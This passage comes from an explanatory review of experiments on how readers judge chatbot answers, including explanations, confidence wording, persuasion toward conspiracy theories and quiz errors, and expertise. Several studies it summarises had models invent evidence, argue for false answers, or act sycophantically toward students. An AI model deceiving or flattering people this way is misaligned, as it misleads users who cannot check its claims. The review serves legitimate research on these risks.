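Matched wording did not help people give better answers. In the multiple-choice experiments, they agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answers to those questions were right 39% of the time. People could tell that an answer was doubtful but didn't know a better one.

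### What an explanation adds

An explanation helps people judge an answer only if it persuades them of right answers more than wrong ones. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested this in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, using problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants were 125 high-school graduates who knew some science but in most cases could not solve the problems. Each person judged eight answers from the model DeepSeek-R1, half of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement. Some saw only the answer. Others also saw either an argument for it that a second model wrote afterwards, or DeepSeek-R1's *reasoning trace*, the text it produced while working on the problem.

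| What people saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60% | 54% | 6 points |
| Answer and an argument for it | 74% | 58% | 16 points |
| Answer and summary of the reasoning trace | 66% | 51% | 15 points |
| Answer and full reasoning trace | 75% | 54% | 21 points |

Palod and colleagues conclude that arguments and reasoning traces are "persuasive but not informative", but their results for the full trace are more favourable. It raised acceptance of right answers by about 15 points without changing acceptance of wrong ones, so it helped people tell the two apart. However, each percentage rests on only about 100 judgements by 25 people, so sampling error alone could move it by 5 points or more. The experiment is therefore too small to show whether the argument made people accept more wrong answers (58% against 54%). None of these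 explanations did much to stop people accepting wrong answers, since they still accepted at least half of them. An explanation that argued both for and against the answer did somewhat better, at 47%.

Feeling helped by an explanation was a poor guide to whether the answer was right. People who said the reasoning trace helped them understand how the model reached its answer accepted the answer 87% of the time, but only 56% of their judgements were correct. Those who found the trace unhelpful accepted 36% of the answers and judged 67% correctly. These were different people reading different traces, so feeling helped may not have caused the mistakes. Many of the unhelpful traces belonged to wrong answers, which suggests that a confusing explanation can be a useful warning, and that training a model to always write clearly would remove that warning.

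An explanation might also reassure readers just by being there. Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Quality Without Usefulness*, using two LLMs, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, as stand-ins for lay readers. The LLMs had to judge how far off another program's prediction of a household's weekly electricity use was likely to be. In one experiment, they got no explanation, the explanation for that week or one for a different week. Their average confidence on a five-point scale was 3.81 with no explanation, 3.95 with the right one and 3.90 with the wrong one. Accuracy was between 45% and 48% in all three cases.

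In another of their experiments, the LLMs' confidence in their own wrong judgements rose from 3.46, when they saw only the prediction and the data behind it, to 3.90, when they also had statistics about the program and a written explanation. Adding the statistics raised confidence to 3.83, and the further increase from adding the explanation was too small to distinguish from chance. The LLMs were also slightly better calibrated when they had all of this information. Their confidence then had almost no relationship to their accuracy, whereas with only the prediction and its data, their more confident judgements were right less often.

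The study had no human participants, and Lukassen and colleagues present the results only as an analogue of human behaviour. The results may matter more for training, where developers often use a model to score another model's answers. If a scorer's confidence rises when it is given an explanation of the wrong week, it is not checking the explanation closely.

### What experienced players went by

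People who know a subject well and have something at stake may read more carefully. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) watched 23 experienced quiz players compete in teams, each with two AI teammates. For part of the game, each team agreed on its own answer, then saw each AI's answer, confidence score and explanation before deciding on a final one. In one round, the teams had to name the element midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table. One AI reasoned correctly but got the arithmetic wrong and answered carbon with 93% confidence. The other correctly answered nitrogen with 87% confidence.

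When humans and AI disagreed, picking the answer with the higher stated confidence worked about as well as tossing a coin. The builders of the 16 systems had used different methods to produce confidence scores, so 90% from one system did not mean the same as 90% from another. The players seem to have realised this, since they gave a confidence score as the reason for only 2.2% of their revised answers.

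Explanations mattered more, though players seldom gave them as a reason (4.4% of cases). They usually relied on whether the two AIs agreed (54.8%) or on their own knowledge (35.0%). Still, teams were 12% more likely to abandon a wrong answer when the explanation cited specific clues from the question.

Gor and colleagues also tested which of 57 features of the explanations predicted that the answer was right and which predicted that players would choose it. The best predictors of a right answer were LLM scores for how well the explanation showed an understanding of the question and how coherent its reasoning was. The best predictors of players' choices were quotations and overlap with the wording of the question. Only one feature, whether the explanation rested on evidence in the question, ranked high on both lists. Quotations and references are easy to add to a wrong answer. *Signals, Evidence,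 and Context* (2026), reviewing controlled studies, notes that citations can increase trust even when their support is weak.

Nobody assigned explanations at random in this tournament, so easier questions may have produced both better explanations and more switching. The players also had teammates to argue with and far more knowledge than most people have when they ask about their health. They switched from a right answer to a wrong one in only 1.7% of cases.

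### Whether tone matters on its own

The experiments on stated certainty don't fully separate the effect of tone from the effect of content, because GPT-3.5 also changed its reasoning when the researchers told it to be unsure. One question asked what two carts have in common just after they collide and stick together (their velocity). An unsure explanation included the possibility that the carts were moving in different directions, which is impossible if they are stuck together. Another unsure explanation ended by endorsing a different option. Readers who lost confidence may have been reacting to the bad physics rather than the tone. In a follow-up with 81 people, Steyvers and colleagues had the models rewrite their default explanations to sound more or less sure. This kept more of the content the same, though a rewrite can still alter the argument. Wording matched to the model's confidence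 again helped readers tell right answers from wrong ones, by about as much as before.

Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, changed only the words that express certainty, which were hedged ("might", "perhaps"), neutral ("likely") or confident ("definitely", "without doubt"). They showed 800 people one picture each, with a short moral scenario, a model's verdict on whether the behaviour was acceptable, and its reasoning. In about three-quarters of the scenarios, the researchers had planted an error in the reasoning.

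| Wording | Said the reasoning contained an error | Agreement with the verdict (1–7) | Trust in the system (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged | 50.4% | 3.70 | 2.56 |
| Neutral | 47.0% | 3.85 | 2.70 |
| Confident | 40.5% | 3.78 | 2.70 |

Confident wording made people less likely to report an error, but it did not make them agree with the verdict or trust the system more. They probably checked the explanations less closely, although some of the drop in reports may be a fall in false alarms. People found about 58% of the planted errors on average, so the lower rates in the table must include explanations with no planted error.

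These results do not flatly contradict those of Steyvers and colleagues. People have their own views on moral questions, and a few adverbs are unlikely to change them, whereas someone who knows nothing about colliding carts has little else to judge an answer by. Participants in the earlier study also each saw 40 answers in varying tones and could notice that some sounded surer than others, while Park's participants saw only one. Someone who uses a single chatbot that always sounds confident is closer to the position of Park's participants.

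Part of the disagreement is about what counts as tone. "I am not sure" is a claim about the answer, and a sensible reader should give it weight if the model's doubts tend to be justified, while "clearly" adds no such information. Doubts that do not track errors only lower readers' confidence, whether the model is right or wrong. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), participants were more confident when the model was right than when it was wrong, so they had some ability to tell the difference. Two of the three ways of displaying the model's uncertainty made participants less confident in their own final answers, but none significantly widened the gap in confidence between right and wrong model answers.

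A cleaner test would use factual questions that readers cannot answer, keep every claim and reason identical, and vary only words like "clearly" and "perhaps". Some readers would see a single tone throughout and others a mixture. If tone changed readers' confidence in the answers only in the mixed group, readers would be responding mainly to differences in tone, and sounding equally sure of everything would do little to make a chatbot more convincing.

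## Whether true claims persuade better than false ones

Convincing wrong answers would matter less if right answers were much more convincing. The *truth advantage* is how much easier it is to persuade people of true claims than of false ones, and its size determines how much a developer gains by fixing errors. If readers accept 80% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, correcting an error makes the answer 60 percentage points more likely to be accepted. Even a developer who cared only about acceptance would then have a strong reason to make the model accurate, and decoupling would tend to correct itself. If readers accept 60% of right answers and 54% of wrong ones, as Palod and colleagues found when people saw only the answer, correcting an error gains 6 points, and better wording may gain more.

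Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, explain why true claims might be much more persuasive than false ones. True claims usually have more and better evidence behind them, and strong arguments persuade people more than weak ones. LLMs can easily produce plenty of arguments for either side, so the better arguments should win. But a claim only has to look like a fact to persuade someone, and a model that is free to invent evidence can supply whatever would be most convincing if true. The argument for a large truth advantage therefore assumes that readers can tell real evidence from invented evidence, which readers without domain expertise often can't do.

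### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

Costello and colleagues ran four experiments with 3,996 American adults. Each participant described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated how likely it was to be true, from 0 to 100. Only people who gave ratings between 25 and 75 continued. An LLM then randomly argued for or against the theory, and participants rated the theory again. An automated fact-check classed 91% of the theories as false and 2% as true, so when the LLM argued for a theory, the theory was nearly always false.

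The instructions in three of the experiments allowed the model to make up evidence. The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o with its safeguards removed, the second used the standard version, and the fourth used newer models.

| Model | Rise in belief when it argued for the theory | Fall in belief when it argued against | False claims when it argued for the theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | 13.6 points | 12.1 points | 26.5% |
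| GPT-4o, standard | 11.9 points | 12.9 points | 22.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 points | 17.1 points | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 points | 25.3 points | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 points | 18.5 points | 82.1% |

True claims did not consistently persuade better than false ones in these experiments. The 95% confidence intervals rule out an advantage for the true side of more than about 1 point in the first experiment and about 3.6 points in the second. Among the newer models, Gemini was better at arguing against the theories and Claude was better at arguing for them. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024), an earlier experiment with GPT-3 and 1,192 people, found that false explanations of news headlines were more convincing than honest ones.

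Participants also failed to notice which model was misleading them. In the first experiment, they rated the arguments for the theories as stronger than the arguments against (4.11 versus 3.84 out of 5) and said they had learned more from them. They rated both models as about equally unbiased. Their trust in AI rose after both kinds of conversation, slightly more after the misleading kind. This may be partly because the misleading model was arguing for a theory that each participant had chosen and already half believed.

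True claims were more persuasive on some other measures. In the first experiment, 16% of people who heard the case against their theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. The false side moved many people a little, while the true side more often changed someone's mind almost completely. The fourth experiment also asked people to write a social media post about the theory and say how likely they would be to share it. The percentage willing to post in favour of the theory fell by 24 points after people heard the case against it, but rose by less than 9 points after Claude, Gemini or Grok argued for it. People seem to be more careful about what they say in public than about what they believe, though this caution may not help someone making a private decision about their own health.

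Corrections also worked. After the first experiment, participants who had heard the case for a theory read a warning that the AI might have used false information, then talked to a second model that rebutted the first model's false claims one by one. Their belief dropped by 19 points, ending about 6 points below its starting level. But the second model had the full transcript and information about which side the first had been told to take. People who get bad advice from a chatbot rarely receive a correction like that, especially within minutes.

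### Steering people towards right and wrong answers

Quiz questions allow a more direct test because each one has a right answer. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), 888 people answered ten two-option questions and earned money for correct answers. Some worked alone, while others chatted with a persuader, who was either another participant who earned a bonus for succeeding or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older model. For each question, the persuader was randomly assigned to argue for the right answer or the wrong one.

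| Condition | Correct answers | Change from working alone |
|---|---|---|
| Working alone | 70.2% | |
| Claude argued for the right answer | 82.4% | +12.2 points |
| A person argued for the right answer | 78.0% | +7.8 points |
| Claude argued for the wrong answer | 55.1% | −15.1 points |
| A person argued for the wrong answer | 62.4% | −7.8 points |

People ended up agreeing with Claude 82% of the time when it was right and 45% of the time when it was wrong. Most of those people would have chosen the same answer without Claude, so the gap doesn't show that true claims persuade much better. Compared with people working alone, Claude moved answers 12 points towards the truth when it was right and 15 points away from it when it was wrong.

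These two figures are hard to compare, however, because people working alone got only 30% of questions wrong, which left much less room for improvement than for harm, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. Claude's help prevented about 41% of the errors people would have made, while its deception led them to miss about 22% of the questions they would have got right, so by that measure truth was nearly twice as persuasive.

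Some of this advantage probably comes from what people already knew. Many of those who would have got a question wrong were presumably guessing, and people who are guessing are easy to persuade. When Jones and colleagues pooled their experiments, the truth advantage was about 1 point for people who were 50% confident in their original answer and about 17 points for those who were 90% confident. If that pattern holds generally, true claims have the largest advantage when the listener already has good reason to believe them, and someone asking about an unfamiliar field gets little protection from false ones.

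People chose the persuader's answer more often when the persuader was Claude than when it was a paid human, by 3.5 percentage points if the answer was right and 10.3 points if it was wrong. In a follow-up study, another model, DeepSeek v3, was more persuasive than the humans only when arguing for wrong answers. The limited room for improving accuracy may also explain part of this pattern.

Quiz takers also showed some sign of noticing bad advice. Over the ten questions, their willingness to follow Claude fell by about 1.6 points per question when it argued for wrong answers, with no clear decline when it argued for right ones.

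### Persuasion by volume

People probably respond to how many apparent facts they are given, which would explain why invented evidence works about as well as real evidence. The main evidence comes from *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), in which 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with LLMs instructed to persuade them. The experiments covered 19 models and 707 issues, and an automated fact-checker assessed 466,769 of the models' claims. The study shows how accuracy changes when developers make a model more persuasive. It does not directly measure whether true claims persuade better than false ones, because many political positions are not simply true or false.

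Extra training raised persuasiveness by up to 51%. In the most successful method, the researchers trained a second model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how far a reply would shift someone's opinion. The chatbot then wrote at least 12 replies at each turn and sent the one with the largest predicted shift. Changing the instructions raised persuasiveness by up to 27%. A model told to focus on facts and evidence moved opinions by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 for one told simply to be as persuasive as possible. Telling the model to appeal to the person's moral values worked less well than telling it simply to be persuasive.

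Model size and personalisation mattered less. A tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model was associated with a gain of 1.6 points, and giving the model information about the person added 0.4. Two versions of GPT-4o thought to be the same size differed by 3.5 points because OpenAI had trained them differently.

The best predictor of persuasiveness was the number of checkable claims. Each additional claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points of extra persuasion, and the number of claims explained 44% of the variation between experimental conditions. In a later experiment, reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), LLMs moved opinions 4.1 points further than coached elite debaters. That lead disappeared when the AI had to write at human speed and keep its messages to about 50 words. This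 is consistent with the number of claims being responsible, but does not prove it, because the restriction changed speed and length together.

More claims also meant a lower share of accurate ones. When told to concentrate on facts, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, and 62% of them were accurate. With other instructions, it made fewer than 10, and 78% were accurate. The instruction therefore gave people roughly 15 true claims and 10 false ones, instead of at most 8 true and 2 false. Someone who can't tell the true claims from the false ones may think the case is much stronger.

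The false claims do not seem to be why the models were persuasive. When the researchers explicitly told one model to fabricate information, its claims became slightly less accurate but it persuaded people no better. The errors probably arose because a model asked for many facts runs out of those it has learned well and continues with ones it has not. Greater persuasion did not always come with lower accuracy, and 81% of all the claims were accurate. But in several comparisons, a model became more persuasive even as its claims became less accurate, so if the errors made it less persuasive, that effect was smaller than the gain from saying more.

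### Allowing only true claims

If people respond to the number of apparent facts, banning false claims should weaken the case for a false belief more than the case against it, because fewer true facts support it. Costello and colleagues tested this in their third experiment by telling standard GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. Arguments against the conspiracy theories were about as effective as before, lowering belief by 11.0 points, but arguments for them raised belief by only 4.6 points, down from 11.9 in the second experiment.

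Part of the drop came from the about 15% of conversations in which the model did not argue for the theory at all, often because it began listing accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory. But even when the model did argue for the theory, it was only 64% as persuasive as it had been without the accuracy rule.

A misleading case can still be built almost entirely from true statements. In the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, standard GPT-4o raised belief in the theories by 11.5 points, nearly as much as overall. It could select suggestive facts and leave out the context that explained them. As with the reply to the asthma patient, checking each statement separately would not reveal the problem.

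GPT-5.2, another of the newer models in the fourth experiment, behaved much as if it had received the accuracy instruction, although its instructions allowed it to invent evidence. When told to argue for a theory, it did so in 21% of conversations, argued against the theory in 62.5% and refused in about 16%. Participants' belief fell by 14 points. Claude, Gemini and Grok argued for the theories in 88–97% of conversations. All four models were among the most advanced of their time, so capability alone does not explain the difference, which probably comes from the developers' choices in training.

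### From persuasion to ordinary advice

In all these experiments, researchers told the models to persuade. Someone who asks a chatbot about a rash is usually talking to a model that was told to help, so the experiments can't show how often ordinary advice is wrong or how strongly it influences people. The high rates of false claims are an especially poor guide to ordinary advice, because most came from models that were allowed to invent evidence.

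How much an AI persuades people also depends on the setting. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026), 3,160 people used a specially built chatbot for everyday tasks. With some of them, the chatbot quietly argued against their view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. After eight weeks, their views had shifted by only 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 after a single openly persuasive conversation.

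The main reason for the difference was probably that the chatbot had little opportunity to persuade. It mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people it was meant to influence never saw a mention. The rest usually saw a brief remark in a conversation about something else. When people ask for advice, they raise the subject themselves and the whole reply is about it. The study by Velez and colleagues therefore gives good reason to doubt that chatbots can easily change views in passing, but less reason to think that people ignore answers they have asked for.

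People's difficulty in telling true evidence from false is the finding most likely to carry over to other settings, because it depends on what they know rather than on the model's instructions. Steyvers and colleagues found the same difficulty when models simply explained their answers. They also found that longer explanations raised readers' confidence, which fits the evidence that people respond to the volume of information.

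The accuracy instruction may work less well for ordinary advice. It worked in the experiments because GPT-4o could often identify which of its claims were false and leave them out. Ordinary advice can go wrong because the model has the facts wrong or weighs them badly, and an instruction to be truthful does not supply the missing knowledge. Wen and colleagues found that training can make such errors more convincing even when nobody asks for deception. The persuasion experiments therefore offer a good way to stop a model from misleading people with claims it can identify as false, but they do not show how to protect readers from its unintentional errors.

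## Why checking an answer takes the knowledge the asker lacks

A patient who knew what a raised carbon dioxide reading means during an asthma attack would have had little reason to ask a chatbot about it. To catch the chatbot's mistake, the patient needed the very knowledge they were asking for. This suggests a general argument with four premises:

1. People ask most where they know least.
2. Judging the content of an answer takes domain expertise, meaning enough knowledge of the field to judge a claim in it on its merits.
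3. Readers without that expertise judge by surface signs, such as length, detail and stated confidence.
4. Models produce those signs for right and wrong answers alike.

If all of this is true, people are worst at spotting errors in the answers they most often ask for. But each premise is only partly true, and in the exceptions a reader who doesn't know the field still has some basis for judging the answer.

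### People ask where they know least

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Passive Expertise-Based Personalization Enough?*, gave 13 users of a business software platform timed certification questions and an AI assistant to consult. The five novices sent the assistant an average of 17.6 messages each, mainly to learn about things they were unsure of. The four experts sent an average of 10.3, mainly to check what they already thought.

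Results from thirteen people sitting an exam cannot establish a general rule, and in much ordinary use the asker can judge the answer. A lawyer who asks for a draft contract can assess the result, and a doctor who has forgotten a dose may recognise the right one on seeing it. But the argument holds as long as many questions come from people who cannot judge the answer, and about two in five chatbot users seek medical advice, most of them presumably without medical training.

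A chatbot may have trouble recognizing a novice from the way they write. In a study by Li and colleagues, many novices copied the exam questions almost word for word, against instructions, so their messages were longer than the experts' and contained more technical terms. The researchers had expected novices to write short, plain questions. A program that guessed expertise from wording would have taken some of these novices for experts and given them brief answers full of jargon.

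### What it takes to judge the content

In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) studied the similar problem of how a layperson can choose between two experts who disagree. He calls a statement *esoteric* if a layperson cannot tell whether it is true, and *exoteric* if they can. The same statement can change from one to the other. Only someone with astronomical knowledge can say today whether there will be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on that day anyone there can look up and see.

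According to Goldman, a layperson usually lacks some of the expert's premises, struggles to judge how strongly the premises support the conclusion, and does not know most of the possible objections. For example, the patient who received the asthma reply could confirm that their neck muscles were not straining, but could not tell how little this counted against the blood test or why a doctor would object to the reply.

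Economists have described much the same difficulty in markets. A buyer can inspect clothes before paying and can judge a wine by drinking it, but may be unable to judge a car repair even afterwards. Darby and Karni (1973) introduced the term *credence goods* for purchases like the repair in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*. They wrote that a person who hires specialised knowledge can evaluate "only the results and not the procedure" (quoted in Schwarz's 2020 lecture slides, *Credence Goods*).

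Economists now use the term "credence good" in two ways. In *The Economics of Credence Goods*, Dulleck and Kerschbamer trace both to Darby and Karni. In the first sense, the seller knows better than the buyer what the buyer needs. In the second, the buyer cannot judge the quality of what they received even after using it. Advice on how urgently to see a doctor is a credence good in the first sense, and often in the second. A patient who waits two days and recovers may have been lucky, so the recovery does not show that waiting was safe. Prevention is especially hard to judge. Karni (2022) analyses dental check-ups and car servicing, where customers cannot tell before or after the service whether they needed it.

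Research on credence goods is largely about fraud. In *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006) ask when experts have an incentive to exploit their customers and which institutions prevent it. A mechanic who recommends an unnecessary repair typically knows it is unnecessary, so honesty would solve the problem. An LLM can give wrong advice because it never learned the relevant fact, and in that case honesty alone would not help the reader.

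Partial knowledge can also leave a customer worse off than none. ServiceMag's *Why Customers Who 'Already Know What's Wrong' Pay More* describes a field experiment in which some customers told a repairer what they thought was wrong. A correct diagnosis did not lower the price, while an incorrect one more than doubled it. Someone who repeats a chatbot's diagnosis to a mechanic runs this risk, since they cannot tell whether it is correct.

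### Answers that carry their own check

A user needs much less domain expertise to judge an answer if something else can check it. The table lists five kinds of task in order of how much of the check comes with the answer.

| Task | What can check the answer | What the reader still has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-checked proof | A program that verifies every step | Whether the formal statement means what the reader had in mind |
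| Tested code | Running the program on test cases | Whether the tests cover the cases that matter |
| Self-contained logic puzzle | The text of the puzzle | Whether each step of the reasoning follows |
| Medical claim | Guidelines, examinations and sometimes the outcome | Which facts matter and how much |
| Judgement about a person | Seldom anything that everyone involved would accept | Whether the description was fair and what would have happened otherwise |

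Someone who cannot follow a single line of a machine-checked proof can still know that its conclusion follows from its assumptions. Tests of code give weaker assurance, because a wrong program can pass all of them, as Wen and colleagues found. Developers can also train models with these automatic checks, so accuracy tends to improve fastest on the tasks where readers need the least expertise to catch an error.

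Logic puzzles fall in the middle because the reader has all the necessary facts but must do the reasoning. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, tested 80 science and engineering students on ten logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. Every student saw ChatGPT-5's answers, and the researchers chose the questions so that six of these were right and four were wrong. They paid students for each correct answer. Some students saw only the AI's answers, while others also saw an explanation or the probability the AI gave to each option.

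| What students saw | Agreed with right answers | Replaced wrong answers with the right one | Students' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Answer and an expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer and the AI's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

The AI's explanations helped students accept right answers and correct wrong ones. Only the students who saw the explanations did better than the AI alone, which scored 60%. This result is an exception to the claim that right and wrong answers look alike, because a student could check each step of an explanation against the passage and see when one did not follow. Even so, these students left more than half of the wrong answers uncorrected.

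People can miss a wrong answer even when all the facts they need are on the page. Cohen and colleagues also tested 100 students on visual puzzles that asked for the missing picture in a pattern. Students working alone got 24.6% right. With AI answers that were right 60% of the time, they got between 53.5% and 60.5%, and adding explanations or probabilities made no clear difference. Students who saw an AI explanation replaced only 16.2% of the wrong answers with the right one, though the differences between the types of help could have been due to chance.

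In a smaller experiment, 27 students solved the visual puzzles alone, then saw the AI's answer, then saw an explanation. After they saw the answer, their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8%, but their confidence barely changed, going from 3.66 to 3.61 on a five-point scale. After the explanation, their confidence rose to 3.81, while their accuracy stayed about the same, at 48.8%.

The difference may arise because LSAT questions and their explanations are both in words, whereas a reader has to translate a verbal explanation of a visual pattern back into shapes. Different models also answered the two sets of puzzles, and the explanations differed in quality, so Cohen and colleagues could not isolate the cause. But the comparison suggests that an explanation helps readers catch errors when they can easily compare each step with something they can already see. Patients often can't check medical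 explanations this way, because the explanations rely on facts about the body that are not in the patients' messages.

### Judging the adviser instead of the answer

Readers who cannot judge the content can look for evidence about the adviser instead of relying on length and tone. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence a layperson might use to choose between experts: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, assessments of their expertise (including credentials), their interests and biases, and their track records. All five are harder to use with a chatbot than with a human expert.

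A layperson who cannot follow a debate may still notice that one expert answers every objection while the other leaves some unanswered. Goldman considers this reasonable, though inconclusive, evidence of greater expertise. Someone who asks a single chatbot hears no opposing expert. They could ask for objections or set two chatbots against each other, but LLMs can produce a plausible reply to almost anything. In the conspiracy experiments, people rated the arguments for mostly false theories as stronger than the arguments against them.

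Goldman doubts that quick, smooth replies are a reliable sign of expertise, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can give them without superior knowledge. A chatbot gives such replies on every subject. Goldman also cites the legal scholar Scott Brewer, who argued that an expert's manner is an especially poor guide to expertise where people pay well for a persuasive one. Training a chatbot on raters' approval creates a similar problem, because it can directly reward a persuasive manner.

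**Agreement.** A second opinion is useful only if the second adviser would have noticed at least some of the first one's errors. Goldman shows this with Bayes' rule, which says how much evidence should change a belief. Suppose two advisers both say that a claim is true. The strength of the evidence is

(how often the first says so if the claim is true ÷ how often if it is false) × (how often the second agrees with the first if the claim is true ÷ how often if it is false)

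If the second adviser repeats whatever the first one says, both numbers in the last bracket are 1, and the second opinion adds nothing. An adviser who agrees 40% of the time also adds nothing if that rate is the same whether the claim is true or false.

Agreement between two LLMs may be weaker evidence than it seems, because models trained on much of the same text can share errors. Suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false, and each adviser is right 80% of the time. One adviser's support raises the claim's probability to 80%. Support from two independent advisers raises it to 94%, but if the second copies the first, it stays at 80%. If both advisers are LLMs, and the second agrees with 90% of the first's right answers and 60% of its wrong ones, their agreement raises the probability to 86%. The quiz players described earlier relied on agreement between two AIs more than on anything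 else.

In *When experts disagree*, Coady objects that Goldman's principle about non-independent advisers is not true in general, and that the formal argument for it depends on an illegitimate assumption. This matters for human experts, whose influence on one another is hard to trace. Researchers can measure how often two LLMs make the same error, but an ordinary user is unlikely to know the result for their kind of question.

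An LLM's closest equivalent to a degree is its scores on exams and benchmarks, which anyone can look up. But a human credential supports broader conclusions. A doctor who recognised every stroke, severe allergic reaction and case of meningitis would probably recognise a dangerous asthma attack too. In tests, ChatGPT Health gave the right advice every time for those three emergencies but usually underestimated the asthma attack.

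An adviser's interests can bias the advice. Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs in which 38% of the reports with nonprofit funding reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those with drug company funding. A chatbot has an advantage over some human advisers because it earns no fee for an operation. However, its developer benefits from satisfied users, and training a chatbot on approval can make it sycophantic. Goldman warns that laypeople find a bias particularly hard to detect when a whole field shares it. If most chatbots lean towards the user's own view, comparing several of them will not reveal the bias.

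Goldman thinks a track record may be a layperson's best evidence of expertise. People who know nothing about air conditioning can see that a technician's repairs keep working and conclude that the technician knows something they do not. This works when a claim that only experts could assess later becomes one that anyone can check, as when a predicted eclipse occurs. It works poorly for credence goods, where the outcome may never show whether the advice was right. A track record is also limited to its own field, so a year of excellent recipes from a chatbot does not show that it can interpret a blood test.

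Goldman concludes that laypeople can sometimes have good reasons to trust one human expert over another, but that their position is "often daunting". With chatbots, the best evidence for such trust comes from systematic tests that someone else has run, and readers have to know how closely those tests match their own question.

### Novices and experts with the same assistant

If checking takes domain expertise, experts should reject more wrong answers than novices without rejecting more right ones. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Knows Best?*, compared 47 trained tutors with 48 people from Prolific, a website for paid research studies. Participants judged whether a tutor had praised a student effectively, for example by crediting the student's effort rather than talent. Two senior tutors and a learning scientist had set the right answers. GPT-4 labelled each example, and the researchers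 made sure that 80% of the labels participants saw were right.

| What participants saw | Group | Errors when the AI was wrong | Errors when the AI was right | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | Tutors | 51.6% | 25.1% | 69.6% |
| No AI | Non-tutors | 53.6% | 22.3% | 71.4% |
| AI label | Tutors | 66.0% | 20.6% | 70.3% |
| AI label | Non-tutors | 75.5% | 13.4% | 74.2% |
| AI label and written explanation | Tutors | 75.0% | 15.6% | 72.6% |
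| AI label and written explanation | Non-tutors | 79.7% | 11.5% | 74.8% |

When shown only the AI's label, tutors followed the AI less than non-tutors did, both when it was wrong (less overreliance) and when it was right (more underreliance). They were no better at telling its right labels from its wrong ones, and because most labels were right, following the AI less lowered their accuracy. Written explanations made both groups follow the AI more, whether it was right or wrong. Unlike in the LSAT experiment, explanations did little to help people tell right answers from wrong ones.

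The tutors may not have been experts at this task. Without the AI, they were no more accurate than the non-tutors, and everyone had just completed a short lesson on effective praise. The experiment is therefore better evidence about people who consider themselves experts than about people who know more. Its result fits the finding by Steyvers and colleagues that people who rated their own knowledge of a subject highly were no better at judging a model's answers.

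The software users in the experiment by Li and colleagues differed more clearly in knowledge. On questions where they consulted the standard assistant, experts scored 68.3% and novices 49.2%. Experts were also more likely to notice and ignore information the assistant had made up, while non-experts often did not. This is consistent with the argument, but the observation covers very few people and comes without a count of how many fabrications each group caught.

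A third experiment shows what can happen when a novice's own mistake shapes the answer. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) asked 24 undergraduates who knew the basics of machine learning to repair two faulty programs, one with a sycophantic chatbot and the other with a corrective one. Both chatbots ran on the same model and received the same information about the student's misconceptions, but the researchers told only the sycophantic one to go along with the student's beliefs.

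Students using the corrective chatbot closed an average of 49.3% of the performance gap between the faulty program and a fully repaired version. Those using the sycophantic chatbot closed an average of 4.8%, which was not clearly better than nothing. Students kept their wrong beliefs when the chatbot agreed with them and tended to revise them when it did not.

Yet students rated both chatbots about equally helpful and reliable, and 17 of the 24 (71%) did not notice the sycophancy. Some blamed themselves, including one who thought the sycophantic chatbot had done worse because their own questions were uninformed. Another student spent several rounds trying to fix irrelevant code and later explained, "when I don't know, I just follow the chatbot". Novices can also rely too little on a good answer. One student dismissed the corrective chatbot's accurate diagnosis and afterwards rated the chatbot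 unreliable because it had disagreed with them.

Bo and colleagues had no expert group, so they did not show that experts would have done better. Their corrective chatbot also had an unusual advantage, because a separate model with access to the solutions identified each student's misconceptions for it. But the experiment shows that people can receive much worse help without noticing, even when they can run a program and see its score. The students could tell from the score that the program still performed badly, but not which advice was responsible.

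### When checking is worth the trouble

The value of expertise depends on how often the model is wrong. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time. An expert accepts 95% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones, while a novice accepts 90% of the right ones and 80% of the wrong ones. These acceptance rates are invented for illustration. The table shows the results for 1,000 answers from this model and 1,000 from a model that is right 99% of the time.

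| Model's accuracy | Reader | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Share of accepted answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | Expert | 30 | 45 | 3.4% |
| 90% | Novice | 80 | 90 | 9.0% |
| 90% | Someone who accepts everything | 100 | 0 | 10.0% |
| 99% | Expert | 3 | 50 | 0.3% |
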